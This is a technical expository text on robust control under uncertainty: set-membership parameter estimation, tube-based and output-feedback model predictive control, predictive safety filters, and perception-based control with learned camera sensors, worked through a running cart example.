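*Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proved that linear systems with many unknown parameters behave similarly. With high probability, the diameter of the set shrinks at least as fast as $1/T$, apart from logarithmic factors, whereas the error bound for least squares shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof requires that the disturbances are independent with mean zero, that they have a known, tight limit and come close to it often enough in every coordinate, and that the data vary in all directions. The bound also grows roughly as the number of state variables to the power 3.5. This is probably a weakness of the proof, since growth in the paper's simulations was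 less steep.

The tightness assumption is demanding. If the designer allows for errors of up to 12 cm when the true limit is 10 cm, the set for $\theta$ never gets narrower than 0.04, however long the cart drives. For larger systems, Li and colleagues likewise proved convergence only to a neighbourhood of the true parameters, with a size proportional to how far the assumed limit exceeds the true one. Setting the limit too low is more dangerous. With an assumed limit of 9 cm, the true $\theta$ drops out of the set as soon as one error exceeds 9 cm, which takes ten moves on average. The set becomes empty after twenty moves on average, and in between, the agent's set does not contain the true value.

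Li and colleagues therefore also learn the limit from data. They find the smallest limit that some choice of parameters could satisfy, which can never exceed the true one, and add a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. The resulting set contains the true parameters with a chosen probability and still shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. On a simulated model of a Boeing 747's flight dynamics, both this method and the one with a known limit gave sets that were smaller than 90% least-squares confidence regions and shrank faster. The comparison somewhat favours the sets, because the formulas for confidence regions tend to have conservative constants. The method must also store another group of constraints for every observation. Less demanding approximations exist, but nobody had established how fast they converge.

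These convergence results depend on the errors being random. If an adversary always adds an error equal to 5% of the commanded distance, the cart behaves exactly as if $\theta$ were 0.05 higher. This error stays within its limit for moves of up to 2 m, so no amount of data from such moves can distinguish it from a higher $\theta$. The set still contains the true value, but it never shrinks to a point.

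Learning parameters is even harder when the state is also uncertain. Polyak, Nazin and colleagues (2002) extended ellipsoidal bounds to this case in *Ellipsoidal Estimation Under Model Uncertainty* and found that the feasible sets are no longer convex. For example, a reading of the product $\theta x$ close to 1 is consistent with $\theta = 2$ and $x = 0.5$, and with $\theta = 0.5$ and $x = 2$. The midpoint, where both are 1.25, gives a product of 1.56, which is inconsistent with the reading. But because ellipsoids are convex, any ellipsoid that contains both explanations also contains the midpoint.

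### Noise without a hard limit

Set-membership estimation with a fixed limit breaks down if the noise follows a bell curve, because sooner or later an error will exceed any limit. Brändle and colleagues replace the limit on each error with a limit on their average square. For a single state variable with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, they keep every parameter value $\theta$ for which

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}(x_{t+1}-\theta z_t)^2 \le \sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt N}\Big)^2.$$

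Here $z_t$ contains known, possibly nonlinear functions of the state and action, and $\kappa$ depends on the required confidence. The left side is the average squared error implied by $\theta$. A single large error no longer eliminates the true $\theta$, as long as the average stays in its usual range.

The resulting set is an ellipsoid around the least-squares estimate. With independent noise, sufficiently varied data and the right $\sigma$, it shrinks to the true parameters, but slowly. Its radius is guaranteed to shrink at a rate of $N^{-1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of samples, so halving the radius may take 16 times as much data. The least-squares estimate itself needs only four times as much to halve its error. In a simulation with three unknown parameters, the volume of the set fell by a factor of about 1,000 as the number of samples rose from a thousand to ten million. This matches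 a rate of $N^{-1/4}$ in each of the three dimensions, which suggests that the slow rate is not just an artefact of the proof.

The method provides an empty-set test for unbounded noise. If the true noise is stronger than assumed, then with enough data even the best-fitting parameters leave errors that are too large on average, and the set becomes empty. Brändle and colleagues tested this on a simulated oscillator whose noise had a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of the assumed 1. By their formula, detecting this difference takes roughly 1,700 samples, and their set did become empty. A rival method based on least squares gave no warning, because its regions are never empty, whatever the data. Its 95% regions contained the true parameters in only 93% of the 100 runs, but a shortfall that small could be due to chance.

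### When the dynamics are unknown

All these methods start from equations for how the state changes, even if some of the parameters are unknown. *Set-based State Estimation for Unknown Dynamical Systems from Noisy Output Data* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) does not require these equations. It assumes a known linear sensor, $y = Cx + v$, where the noise $v$ has either a known limit or a known distribution. The training data consist of recorded actions and sensor readings, with no measurements of the true state.

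The method learns a box of likely readings for each time step, with a centre and width that depend on the agent's actions up to that point. A linear program fits this dependence, keeping the boxes small while penalising training runs whose readings fall outside them. The possible states are then all those that could produce a reading in the box, given the permitted noise.

Pantazis and Chong prove that if two states produce the same noiseless reading, the set from this construction contains both or neither. If the state can take any value and the sensor misses some direction entirely, every non-empty set is therefore infinitely long in that direction. To rule this out, they assume that different states always produce different noiseless readings.

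That assumption excludes many ordinary systems. Suppose a cart rolls freely at a constant speed. Its state includes both position and speed, but its sensor measures only position. An agent that knows the equations of motion can combine readings of 5.0 m and 6.0 m, taken one second apart, to infer a speed between 0.6 and 1.4 m/s, because the equations relate speed to the change in position. Without them, a position reading is compatible with every speed.

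With high confidence over the random draw of training runs, the guarantee limits the probability that, at one or more steps of a new run, the true state lies outside its set or the set is larger than a learned threshold. The training runs and the new run must be independent and come from the same distribution, so in practice the controller and conditions must stay the same. In simulations of a nonlinear system with two state variables, Pantazis and Chong trained on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 runs of 15 steps and tested on 2,500 new ones. More training data led to fewer violations and a tighter guarantee.

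Those simulations used a hard limit on the sensor noise, so the current reading alone gives a better answer than the learned sets. The true state must lie within the permitted noise around that reading, a set with a diameter of 0.28. The learned sets can't be smaller, because they allow for the same noise and for every other reading in the box. They are more useful for predicting the next state before its reading arrives.

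## How does a planner keep within limits when it knows its state only roughly?

*Model predictive control* (MPC) uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first, then plans again. It suits systems with hard limits because the planner can include the limits in its calculation. But a plan that respects the limits in the model may still break them in practice, because the model and the state estimate are slightly wrong. *Tube MPC* therefore surrounds the planned trajectory with a set, the *tube*, that provably contains the true trajectory. The planner accepts a plan only if the whole tube lies within the limits.

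### Planning with a known state

Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005), in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*, developed a version for linear systems whose state the controller measures exactly. The true system moves according to $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k$, but the planner works with a *nominal* copy that has no errors:

$$\bar x_{k+1} = A\bar x_k + B\bar u_k.$$

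If the agent simply carried out the planned actions $\bar u_k$, small errors could add up. A cart that rolls 0.1 m too far at every step would be 1 m ahead of its plan after ten steps. The controller therefore adds a correction proportional to the deviation from the plan:

$$u_k = \bar u_k + K(x_k - \bar x_k).$$

Subtracting the nominal equation from the true one shows how the deviation $s_k = x_k - \bar x_k$ develops:

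$$s_{k+1} = (A+BK)s_k + w_k.$$

The plan has cancelled out, so how far the system strays from it does not depend on where the system is going. A designer can therefore compute the tube before the system starts.

For the cart, $A$ and $B$ are both 1. With $K = -0.5$, each correction removes half the deviation, so $s_{k+1} = 0.5s_k + w_k$. If the deviation is at most 0.2 m, it will be at most $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$ m at the next step. The interval [−0.2, 0.2] is therefore a *robust invariant set*, meaning that once the deviation is inside, it stays there as long as the errors remain within their bounds.

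The next step is *constraint tightening*. The cart must stay at or below 10 m and may be 0.2 m ahead of its plan, so the plan must stay at or below 9.8 m. Corrections also use up some of the cart's ability to move. If it can move at most 1 m per step, corrections of up to 0.1 m leave 0.9 m for the plan. In general, if $X$ and $U$ are the sets of permitted states and actions and $R$ is the robust invariant set, the plan must satisfy

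$$\bar x_k \in X \ominus R, \qquad \bar u_k \in U \ominus KR.$$

The *Pontryagin difference* $X \ominus R$ is the set of points that stay in $X$ whichever element of $R$ we add to them.

The planner then solves an ordinary MPC problem with these stricter limits. In the version by Mayne, Seron and Raković, it also chooses where the nominal trajectory starts, as long as the true state is inside the tube. If the cart is at 5.1 m, for example, the plan may start anywhere from 4.9 m to 5.3 m. They proved that the state converges exponentially to the invariant set around the target. New disturbances keep arriving, so we can't expect the state to settle at the target itself.

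### Why a plan will still exist at the next step

The planner looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it can produce a plan that respects every limit but that no acceptable plan can follow. For example, a three-second plan could end with a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 5 metres behind a parked truck.

To prevent this, the planner requires the nominal trajectory to end in a *terminal set*. From any state in this set, a simple, known controller can keep the nominal system in the set forever without breaking the tightened limits. For the car, the terminal set could be the states in which it has stopped at a safe distance. The cart in the example has no momentum, so its terminal set can include any position up to 9.8 m, and the simple controller commands no movement.

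The terminal set makes the planning problem *recursively feasible*, meaning that if a plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. Dropping the current plan's first action and adding one from the terminal controller at the end gives a shifted plan for the next step. This plan respects the tightened limits because the steps kept from the old plan already did, and the added step stays in the terminal set. The true state also stays inside the tube because the deviation cannot leave the robust invariant set. The planner can therefore always use the shifted plan if it finds nothing better. This argument assumes that a first plan exists.

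### Planning with an estimated state

Mayne, Raković, Findeisen and Allgöwer extended the method to estimated states in 2006. They bounded the estimate's error and how far the estimate could stray from the plan, then combined the two bounds. In *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme* (2019), Lorenzetti and Pavone analyse the two errors together, as Kögel and Findeisen did in 2017, and obtain a narrower tube.

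The state estimate $\hat x_k$ comes from an *observer* with a fixed gain $L$, which has the same structure as a Kalman filter:

$$\hat x_{k+1} = L(y_k - C\hat x_k) + A\hat x_k + Bu_k, \qquad y_k = Cx_k + v_k.$$

The controller cannot compare the plan with the true state, so it uses the estimate: $u_k = \bar u_k + K(\hat x_k - \bar x_k)$. Let $e_k = x_k - \hat x_k$ be the *estimation error* and $d_k = \hat x_k - \bar x_k$ the *tracking error*. The true state deviates from the plan by their sum, $e_k + d_k$.

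Subtracting the observer's equation from the true system's, and using $y_k - C\hat x_k = Ce_k + v_k$, gives

$$e_{k+1} = (A-LC)e_k + w_k - Lv_k.$$

Subtracting the nominal equation from the observer's gives

$$d_{k+1} = (A+BK)d_k + LCe_k + Lv_k.$$

As with the Kalman filter, the agent's actions do not affect the estimation error. The estimation error affects the tracking error, because a wrong estimate leads to a wrong correction. The perception error $v_k$ appears in both equations with opposite signs, so a reading that increases one error reduces the other. A designer who bounds the errors separately loses this information.

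Now let $R$ be a robust invariant set for the pair $(e,d)$. The tightened limits are

$$\bar x_k \in X \ominus \{e+d : (e,d)\in R\}, \qquad \bar u_k \in U \ominus \{Kd : (e,d)\in R\}.$$

If the errors start in $R$ and a first plan exists, the true system stays within its limits at every step. Lorenzetti and Pavone set the initial nominal state equal to the estimate, then start each new plan at the nominal state that the previous plan predicted. No errors affect the nominal system, so by the shifting argument, a plan within the tightened limits always exists. The pair $(e_k, d_k)$ stays in $R$ because $R$ is invariant. The true state is $\bar x_k + e_k + d_k$ and the action is $\bar u_k + Kd_k$, so by the definition of $\ominus$ both are within their real limits.

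In this scheme, new readings affect the corrections but never the plan, so the planning problem is no larger than it would be with perfect measurements. However, the planner can't take advantage of readings that locate the state more precisely than the worst case.

### The cart's tube

With an observer gain of 0.5 and a feedback gain of −0.5, the cart's errors follow

$$e_{k+1} = 0.5e_k + w_k - 0.5v_k, \qquad d_{k+1} = 0.5d_k + 0.5e_k + 0.5v_k.$$

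The simplest approach is to bound the estimation error first and then the tracking error. The term $w_k - 0.5v_k$ is at most 0.2 m, so once the estimation error is within 0.4 m, it stays there ($0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4$). In the second equation, $0.5e_k + 0.5v_k$ is then at most 0.3 m, which limits the tracking error to 0.6 m. Adding the two limits gives a tube that extends 1.0 m on either side of the plan, so the planner may aim for 9.0 m.

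This calculation combines errors that cannot occur together. The estimation error approaches +0.4 m only if the sensor keeps reading 0.2 m short, but the 0.6 m limit on the tracking error assumes that the estimation error stays at +0.4 m while the sensor reads 0.2 m long.

We can find the true worst case by following how each error affects the cart's position. If the cart rolls 0.1 m too far once, it is ahead of its plan by 0.1, 0.1, 0.075, 0.05 and 0.031 m on the next five steps, and by steadily smaller amounts after that, for a total of 0.4 m. The deviation does not shrink at first because the estimate does not yet include a reading from the new position. A single reading that is 0.2 m short puts the cart ahead of its plan by 0, 0.05, 0.05, 0.0375 and 0.025 m, and so on, for a total of 0.2 m.

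Because the system is linear, the deviation at any moment is the sum of what remains from all past errors, so it can never exceed $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$ m. The disturbance contributes up to 0.4 m and the sensor up to 0.2 m, so the sensor's largest error passes to the position with a gain of 1. With the same controller and error bounds, the planner can aim for 9.4 m instead of 9.0 m.

A tube of 0.6 m is exactly wide enough. Suppose the plan is to wait at 9.4 m, but the sensor always reads 0.2 m short and the cart always rolls 0.1 m too far. The cart settles at its limit of 10.0 m, where the sensor reads 9.8 m and the estimate is 9.6 m. It stays there because the correction of −0.1 m cancels the extra roll at every step.

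Lorenzetti and Pavone compared their scheme with the 2006 scheme on a system with two state variables. The older scheme tightened the limits on the two variables by 33% and 82% more, and the limit on the control by 59% more. Its average cost over 1,000 simulated runs without disturbances was 41% higher. But the older scheme can choose where the nominal trajectory starts, so it found plans from some states near the limits where the newer scheme could not.

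### Narrower tubes

A tube is *conservative* if it allows for larger deviations than the system will experience. Analysing the errors jointly removes one source of conservatism, but the worst case may still be very unlikely. If the cart's errors are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, its deviation from the plan has a standard deviation of 0.11 m, so 0.6 m is more than five standard deviations. But a badly calibrated sensor and worn wheels could produce the constant errors that put the cart at its limit.

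Updating the error bounds while the system runs can narrow the tube. The 0.4 m limit on the estimation error holds before the cart takes any readings, but particular readings may locate the cart more precisely. Set-membership estimation earlier placed it between 5.95 m and 6.3 m, so an estimate at the midpoint is wrong by at most 0.175 m.

Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2021), in *Robust output feedback model predictive control using online estimation bounds*, use current bounds of this kind to predict the tube's size at each future step. Writing $\bar e$ and $\bar d$ for the limits on the cart's two errors, the rules would be

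$$\bar e_{i+1} = 0.5\bar e_i + 0.2, \qquad \bar d_{i+1} = 0.5\bar d_i + 0.5\bar e_i + 0.1.$$

If the plan starts at the midpoint, the tube extends 0.175 m on either side at first, 0.475 m after one step and 0.68 m after two. At later steps it approaches 1.0 m on either side, because these rules bound the errors separately. The shifting argument works only if an updated limit is never larger than the one predicted in the previous plan. The controller can ensure this by keeping the predicted limit whenever a new calculation gives a larger one.

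Nonlinear systems need a different kind of tube because subtracting the nominal equation no longer cancels the plan. How a drone responds to a gust, for example, may depend on its angle. Köhler and colleagues use *contraction*, the property that a suitable feedback brings any two trajectories closer together. They look for a measure of distance $V$ such that, with this feedback,

$$V_{k+1} \le \rho V_k + \text{(a term for the disturbance)}, \qquad \rho < 1.$$

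The tube then consists of all states within a certain distance of the plan, and a single number describes its size. The planner needs little extra computation, but someone must first find a suitable $V$ and feedback, which may not exist for every system.

They tested the approach on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, of which the sensors measured five. The drone had to fly as far as possible in one direction without passing a limit at 4 m. It could fly closer to the limit with the updated bounds than with a tube of fixed size. Set-membership estimation gave the best result and reduced the bound on the estimation error by 75% on average. *Moving horizon estimation*, which fits a trajectory to a recent window of readings, reduced the bound by 40% in about 5% of the computing time.

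Even so, the bounds were typically ten or more times larger than the true errors. Köhler and colleagues attribute this mainly to the number of disturbances. Their model has 15 at every step, and random disturbances are very unlikely to all act in the worst direction at once.

### Optimising the response itself

So far, the designer has chosen the gains first and calculated the tube afterwards. *System level synthesis*, which John Doyle and others developed in the 2010s, instead optimises how the whole feedback loop responds to errors. If the state is known, the deviation from the plan and the correction are both sums over past disturbances:

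$$s_k = \sum_{i\ge 0} D_i w_{k-1-i}, \qquad u_k - \bar u_k = \sum_{i\ge 0} M_i w_{k-1-i}.$$

The matrix $D_i$ describes how much of a disturbance remains $i$ steps after it first appears, and $M_i$ describes the correction at that time. A linear controller can produce these responses if

$$D_0 = I, \qquad D_{i+1} = AD_i + BM_i,$$

provided that they die out. These equations are linear in the unknown matrices, and the width of the tube is a convex function of them. A computer can therefore find the best response reliably. The same width is generally not a convex function of the gain $K$, so searching over gains directly may end at a poor solution.

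Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, had already used these equations to design tubes, and also required each disturbance's effect to disappear completely after a fixed number of steps. Their example has upper limits of 1.85 on position and 2 on speed, and a control limit of 2.4. Disturbances of up to 0.5 affect both position and speed. A linear program chose the matrices so that the tube and the corrections took up as little of the available range as possible. From the matrices they report, corrections can reach 0.88 and the tube's half-width is 0.925 in position and 1.0 in speed, so even this optimised tube halves the position and speed limits that the planner can use.

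When the state is known only roughly, the designer also optimises the responses to perception errors. The cart's tube is narrowest when the controller corrects the full difference between the latest reading and the plan, $u_k = \bar u_k - (y_k - \bar x_k)$. The deviation from the plan at the next step is then $w_k - v_k$, which is at most 0.3 m. This is the same controller that originally drove the cart to 10.3 m, except that it now aims at 9.7 m instead of 10 m.

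No controller can guarantee a deviation smaller than 0.3 m. The cart might be 0.2 m ahead of its plan with a sensor that reads 0.2 m short, or 0.2 m behind it with a sensor that reads 0.2 m long. The sensor reading is the same in both cases, so the controller gives the same command. If the cart then rolls 0.1 m too far in the first case and stops 0.1 m short in the second, the two possible positions are 0.6 m apart, so at least one must be 0.3 m or more from the plan.

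| Cart controller and analysis | Largest deviation from plan | Plan may aim for | Largest correction per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains of 0.5 and −0.5, errors bounded separately | 1.0 m | 9.0 m | 0.3 m |
| Same gains, errors analysed jointly | 0.6 m | 9.4 m | 0.2 m |
| Response with the narrowest tube | 0.3 m | 9.7 m | 0.5 m |

The narrowest tube requires the largest corrections, because the controller reacts fully to every wrong reading. If the cart can move at most 1 m per step, the plan can use only 0.5 m of that, compared with 0.8 m under the gentler controller. A designer who cares about speed or wear might therefore prefer the wider tube.

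### Unknown parameters and measured error bounds

All these tubes require a model and error bounds. *Adaptive Output Feedback MPC with Guaranteed Stability and Robustness* (Dey and Bhasin, 2025) allows some of the model's parameters to be unknown within a given set. An observer estimates the state and the parameters at the same time. An inner tube contains the future state estimates, and adding the possible estimation errors gives an outer tube that contains the true state. Dey and Bhasin proved that the planning problem is recursively feasible and that the state converges to a bounded set.

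In a simulation with four state variables, two of them measured, the system respected all its limits even though one variable started exactly at its limit. On a smaller system, the method could find a first plan from a larger starting region than an earlier adaptive scheme could, because its bounds on the estimation error shrink over time. The uncertainty in the first example was mild. Only four of the sixteen parameters were unknown, and the possible values of three of those differed by less than 1%. The sensors had no noise, so the state was hard to estimate only because they did not measure two of the variables. The method also calculates its safety margins from the original set of possible parameter values, so learning improves the predictions but does not shrink the set that the tube has to cover.

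Benders, Köhler and colleagues (2025) derive a robot's error bounds from data in *From Data to Safe Mobile Robot Navigation*. They note that many tube methods assume simple disturbances that are unrealistic in experiments, and that one set of quadrotor flights relied on added safety margins of over half a metre. Their software uses moving horizon estimation to find the disturbances and sensor errors that best explain recorded commands and noisy sensor readings. It updates its assumptions about how large each tends to be and repeats the estimation until the assumptions settle. It then draws one box around all the estimated disturbances and another around the estimated sensor errors.

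The software uses these boxes to design a feedback controller and a tube. In quadrotor simulations with a substantially wrong model and noisy measurements, the whole process took less than two hours, and the controller respected its limits and always found a plan. The safety proof holds only if future errors stay inside the boxes. The data can't guarantee this, since the boxes cover estimates of past errors and a new flight may encounter stronger wind.

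### Safety filters for other controllers

The tube can also protect a system whose actions come from another source, such as a trained neural network. A *predictive safety filter* checks each proposed action before the system carries it out. If a safe plan can follow the action, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest action that a safe plan can follow, by minimising $\|u_{\text{proposed}} - u\|^2$ subject to the same constraints as in tube MPC.

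Suppose the cart uses its joint tube of 0.6 m, and the plan and the estimate both place it at 9.0 m. If a learned policy proposes a 0.3 m move, the nominal position becomes 9.3 m and the filter leaves the move unchanged. If the policy proposes a 0.8 m move, the nominal position would be 9.8 m, so the filter shortens the move to 0.4 m.

Earlier predictive filters generally assumed the state was known. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2022) combines such a filter with the estimation bounds and contraction-based tubes of Köhler and colleagues. Each plan must end in a set from which a backup controller can respect the limits forever. The backup controller may take the state out of this set while still respecting the limits, so the shifting argument no longer guarantees a new plan of full length. If replanning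 fails, the filter plans over the steps left in the last successful plan. If replanning keeps failing until no steps are left, the backup controller takes over.

They proved that the system stays within its limits whatever the original controller proposes, as long as the error bounds hold and a first plan exists. In a simulation of a mass on a nonlinear spring, the proposed actions followed a sine wave and, without the filter, immediately pushed the mass past its limit. With the filter, the mass stayed within the limit for all 60 steps, although the sensor measured only its position. The proof makes no assumptions about how the original controller works, so it also covers a neural network. But it requires the designer to know the equations of motion and how the sensor's readings depend on the state.

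### When no plan fits

One objection to worst-case tubes is that they may leave the planner with no feasible plan. Suppose the cart has to wait inside a loading bay with a limit on each side. If the designer bounds the errors separately, the tube is 2.0 m wide, so the bay must be at least that wide. Analysing the errors jointly reduces the minimum width to 1.2 m, and the best possible controller reduces it to 0.6 m.

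In a bay 1.5 m wide, a planner using the separate bounds finds no plan, even though the same controller is provably safe there. A bay of 1.0 m needs a different controller, and in a bay of 0.5 m no controller can guarantee safety. The planner reports "no feasible plan" in all three cases, so the designer has to find out whether the analysis, the controller or the hardware is responsible. Better hardware may help less than expected. Halving the sensor's error bound narrows the joint tube only from 0.6 m to 0.5 m, because most of its width comes from the wheels.

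When guarding against the worst case is too demanding, a designer can use *stochastic MPC*, which caps the probability of breaking a limit. If the cart's errors are independent and evenly spread, a margin of 0.33 m, or three standard deviations, is enough at more than 99% of steps. But a sensor that always reads 0.2 m short violates the independence assumption and can use up most of that margin by itself.

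An agent that finds no first plan can refuse to start, which is usually acceptable for a parked cart, but it may not have that option once it is moving. Recursive feasibility assumes that the limits do not change unexpectedly, so it does not help if a pedestrian steps into the planned path. To cover that case, the designer must include the pedestrian's possible movements in the limits from the start, which leaves even less room for a plan.

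## What changes when a learned sensor gets worse away from its training data?

The cart's tubes rely on its sensor never being off by more than 0.2 m, wherever the cart is. That may be reasonable for a laser rangefinder, but a neural network that processes camera images is often accurate only on images similar to its training data. The argument for an error bound then becomes circular, because the perception error is small only while the agent stays near the training data, and the agent stays near the data only if the perception error is small. For example, a wrong reading may take a car towards the edge of the road. If the training data has few images from there, the next error may be larger and take the car out further.

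### A bound that depends on itself

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, worked out when an agent can escape this circle. They consider a linear system with a known model and a network that reads part of the state, such as the position, from camera images. At the training states, the perception error is at most $R_0$. Within some radius $r$ of a training state, it grows by at most $S$ for each unit of distance:

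$$\|v\| \le R_0 + S \times (\text{distance from the training data}).$$

Let $D$ be the largest distance between the system and its training data, and $D_0$ what that distance would be with perfect perception. Let $g$ be the loop's sensitivity to sensor error, meaning the largest deviation that perception errors of up to 1 unit can cause. In a linear system the effects add up, so

$$D \le D_0 + g\,(R_0 + S D), \qquad\text{or}\qquad (1 - gS)\,D \le D_0 + gR_0.$$

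If $gS$ is below 1, dividing by $1-gS$ gives a limit on the distance, and substituting that limit into the error bound gives a limit on the perception error:

$$D \le \frac{D_0 + gR_0}{1-gS}, \qquad \|v\| \le \frac{R_0 + S D_0}{1-gS}.$$

The perception error formula in the 2019 paper appears to omit the factor $S$ in front of $D_0$. The requirement $gS < 1$ is the small-gain condition, applied to the part of the error that grows with distance. The limit on $D$ must also be no larger than $r$, because nothing is known about the error beyond that radius.

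This derivation is not circular, even though it uses $D$ to limit the error and the error to limit $D$, because each position depends only on earlier readings. If the system has stayed within the limit so far, its past errors were small enough to keep the next position within the limit too, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

Suppose the cart has to wait at one spot on the track, and the designer replaces its sensor with a camera trained only on images from that spot. Let $R_0 = 0.2$ m and $S = 0.5$. With the gains of 0.5 and −0.5 used earlier, the sensitivity is 1 and the wheels alone can put the cart 0.4 m from its plan. If the perception error never exceeded 0.2 m, the tube would extend 0.6 m on either side of the plan. But at 0.6 m from the training data, the error can reach 0.5 m, so the tube has to extend 0.9 m on either side. At 0.9 m, the error can reach 0.65 m, which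 extends the tube to 1.05 m. Repeating the calculation brings the tube closer to 1.2 m on either side, the limit given by the formula.

| Growth of the error, $S$ | Largest deviation from plan | Largest perception error | Plan may aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 m | 0.2 m | 9.4 m |
| 0.25 | 0.8 m | 0.4 m | 9.2 m |
| 0.5 | 1.2 m | 0.8 m | 8.8 m |
| 0.75 | 2.4 m | 2.0 m | 7.6 m |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | nowhere |

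At $S = 1$, each round of the calculation adds 0.6 m. A network that returns the same position for every image has an error growth rate of $S = 1$, because its error changes by 1 m for every metre the cart moves. If it always reports that the cart is 0.2 m short of its plan, the controller adds a 5 cm correction at every step. If the wheels also roll 10 cm too far each time, the cart advances 15 cm per step until it hits the wall.

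A different controller can narrow the tube but can't make $S = 1$ acceptable. The tube is narrowest when the controller corrects the full difference between each reading and the plan, which reduces it from 1.2 m to 0.6 m at $S = 0.5$. But that controller's sensitivity is also 1, and no linear controller that holds the cart in place can have a lower sensitivity, because a constant offset in the readings eventually produces an equal offset in the position.

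### Is the condition too strict?

Small-gain arguments are often conservative, so a loop might be safe even when $gS$ exceeds 1. Dean and colleagues proved that the condition can't be relaxed for systems in which a constant perception error does as much damage as any other error of the same size. Whenever $gS$ is 1 or more, each such system has an error function with slope $S$ that stops it from settling at its target. The cart is one of these systems, because a reading that is too short only ever pushes it forwards, and the effects of repeated short readings add up. The 2019 paper's example is another, an object with a position and a speed under an LQG controller, which suggests that such systems are not unusual. In other systems, the effects of a constant error partly cancel, and the condition may be stricter than necessary.

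Dean and colleagues also use the condition to design the controller, adding it as a constraint in system level synthesis, which optimises the loop's responses directly. A controller that reacts less to its readings is less sensitive to perception errors, but it also follows a moving target less closely, which may take the system further from the training data. The designer has to balance these two effects. If the network is poor or the task strays too far from the training data, no controller will satisfy the constraint.

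To estimate $S$, they collect a second set of images around each training state and take the steepest growth in error that they observe. The true slope may be steeper between the samples, so they add a margin. If every nearby state is within $\delta$ of a sample and $\hat S$ is the steepest observed slope, then

$$S \le \hat S\,(1 + \delta/\tau) + L\,\delta/\tau.$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the error can change between any two nearby states, and $\tau$ is a distance from the training state beyond which the steepest slope occurs. With every state within 1 cm of a sample, $\tau = 10$ cm, $L = 1$ and an observed slope of 0.4, the bound is 0.54. The designer has to assume values for $L$ and $\tau$, since a finite set of images can't rule out a narrow spike in the error between two samples.

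### Tests with camera images

Dean and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of images. The simple images were 64 × 64 pixels and showed a blurry white circle on a black background. A linear function estimated the circle's position. The realistic images came from a dashboard camera in CARLA, a driving simulator. For these they tried both a convolutional neural network trained on about 30,000 images and a mapping program that matched each new image to one of about 200 reference images. In each case a simulated vehicle with known dynamics had to follow a repeating path close to the training data.

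The perception error grew with distance from the nearest training point for all three methods, roughly as the theory assumes. Over 200 runs, the controllers designed with the extra constraint stayed near the training data. Two standard controllers moved away from it, and then both perception and control failed. One was an LQG controller, and the other minimised the worst-case deviation but assumed a fixed maximum error, so its design didn't account for the error growing away from the training data.

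The robust controller also worked with the mapping program, although that program may violate the slope assumption when it fails to match an image. Dean and colleagues suggest that the vehicle avoided such failures by staying close to the reference images. The tests favour the method in one respect, because they fit the basic theory's assumption that the same vehicle state always produces the same image. On a real road, rain or a parked van can change the image while the vehicle's position and speed stay the same.

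### Why a low average error is not enough

Machine-learning engineers usually judge a network by its average error on test images. Suppose the cart's camera is perfect at 999 of 1,000 evenly spaced positions and reads 5 m short at the other. Its average error is only 5 mm, but if the bad position is next to the wall, the cart will hit the wall.

*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which an error at a single point is enough to destabilise a system. The system is unstable without feedback. Its sensor reports zero at one point inside an interval and everywhere outside it, but is perfect elsewhere, so the average error inside the interval is zero. The system starts inside the interval and all its targets lie there too, but one of them takes it to the bad point. The controller reacts to the false zero with a command that carries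 the system to the edge of the interval. The sensor reports zero there as well, so the controller never corrects the deviation, which grows exponentially.

The average error also depends on which states the agent visits, and a new controller changes those states. The 2019 paper points out that if engineers collect images with one controller and use them to build another, the second will encounter different images. Safety therefore requires a *pointwise* bound, which limits the error at every state the system might reach, however rarely.

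One way to get such a bound is to collect training images along the whole track. If the cart is never more than 10 cm from a training position, the error is at most 0.3 m even at $S = 1$. The cart's tube is then 0.7 m, whereas it had no limit when the images came from a single spot. A 10-metre track needs only 50 images. A 10-metre square with the same spacing needs 2,500, and a system with six variables and 50 values of each would need over 15 billion.

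Dean and Recht proved a guarantee of this kind for a simple learning method. The method estimates the system's position from a new image by averaging the recorded positions of similar training images, giving more weight to closer matches. Counting only very similar images leaves few to average out the noise in the recorded positions, but counting less similar ones mixes in images from positions further away. The system collects training images across the whole region by driving to randomly chosen points while a simple but noisy sensor records its position.

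With high probability, the error is then small at every point of the sampled region. A controller can treat the estimate as exact and lose little performance, provided that the remaining errors can't push the system out of that region. With $T$ training images and $p$ measured variables, the upper bound on this loss shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(p+4)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes about 32 times as many images with one variable, 64 times as many with two and 1,024 times as many with six.

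Collecting that many samples may be practical for a drone that measures two position coordinates, but not for a robot arm with many joints. The proof also requires that each measured position produces a different image, so it excludes a corridor with identical doors. Its sample sizes apply to one learning method, and a network might do better if the images have a simpler structure. An engineer would still have to show that it does so at every point.

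### Barrier functions with imperfect perception

A *control barrier function* offers another way to use a pointwise error bound. It is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, chosen so that at every safe state some action satisfies

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h).$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly $h$ may decrease, and at the edge it may not decrease at all. Suppose the cart's motor sets its speed $u$ directly and without error. With $h = 10 - x$ and $\alpha(h) = h$, the condition becomes $u \le 10 - x$. At 8 m the cart may move towards the wall at up to 2 m/s, and at 10 m it may not move forwards.

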